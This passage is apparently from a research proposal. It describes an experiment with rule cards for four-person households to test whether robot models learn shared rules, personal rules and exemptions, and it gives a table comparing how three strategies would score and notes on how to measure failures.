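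1. **Assign the rules.** Each member of a four-person household receives a private card. Some rules are on all four cards, some on only one, and one card grants an exemption. Each card also sets a small fee for some action, which creates a dislike of known strength.
2. **Give everyone the same errands.** This keeps the person and the task from always occurring together. The kettle contains cold water, a red label marks it as "hot", and a doll takes the child's place.
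3. **Plant the rare situations.** The doll sits in the corner on three of each person's 60 kettle trips, as in the earlier calculation. One person never meets the doll during training, which tests whether the model applies a shared rule to someone it hasn't observed in that situation.
4. **Compare models on the same recordings.** These should include a pooled model, a separate model for each person, a mixture and a two-level model. Each runs once with names and once without.
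5. **Test the robot on behalf of each person.** Every rule must matter in at least one new situation, and some detours should be long enough that a mere dislike gives way.

Three scores then describe different failures:

- **Missed shared rules:** how often the robot breaks a common rule when working for someone it binds.
- **Wrongly imposed rules:** how often it applies a rule from the cards to someone who doesn't have it or is exempt.
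- **Lost personal rules:** how often it breaks a personal rule when working for the person who has it.

Suppose a household has five shared rules, one personal rule per person, and one exemption for Dov. That makes 36 combinations of person and rule. The table shows how three simple strategies would score.

| Strategy | Missed shared rules | Wrongly imposed rules | Lost personal rules | Correct overall |
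|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply every rule to everyone | 0 of 19 | 13 of 13 | 0 of 4 | 64% |
| Keep only rules that nobody breaks | 3 of 19 | 0 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 81% |
| Apply whatever most people do | 0 of 19 | 1 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 86% |

The strategy with the highest overall accuracy loses every personal rule, so a robot that ignores individuals would score well if researchers reported only that number. They should also separately count bans that appear on nobody's card and dislikes that the robot treats as absolute.

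Safety violations should count whether or not the robot finishes the task. *LIBERO-PeRM* scores satisfaction as zero whenever the task fails, which makes sense for preferences. In the kitchen, that rule would give the same score to a robot that stops safely at the stove and one that spills the kettle over the doll.

A model can always lose fewer personal rules by forbidding more, so models should be compared when they wrongly impose the same number of rules. In that comparison, a two-level model should lose fewer personal rules than the pooled model and miss fewer shared rules than the separate models. If it did neither, its extra structure would have no practical value in this setting. Thirty households would supply 120 personal rules, enough to measure a 10% loss rate with a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, or somewhat larger if errors cluster in particular homes.

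People may follow a rule from a card more strictly than one of their own, or forget it more often. The researchers should therefore record slips and repeat the experiment with the household's real rules, interviewing each person separately before the household discusses them. These answers would be a less certain standard than the cards. When Abdo and colleagues arranged 11 objects according to 16 people's own answers about every pair, only five people accepted the result unchanged, partly because the answers were inconsistent.

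Even without a robot, interviews in a few dozen homes could provide first estimates of how often people have private rules and exemptions. A hierarchical model could use these estimates as starting values for α and ε.
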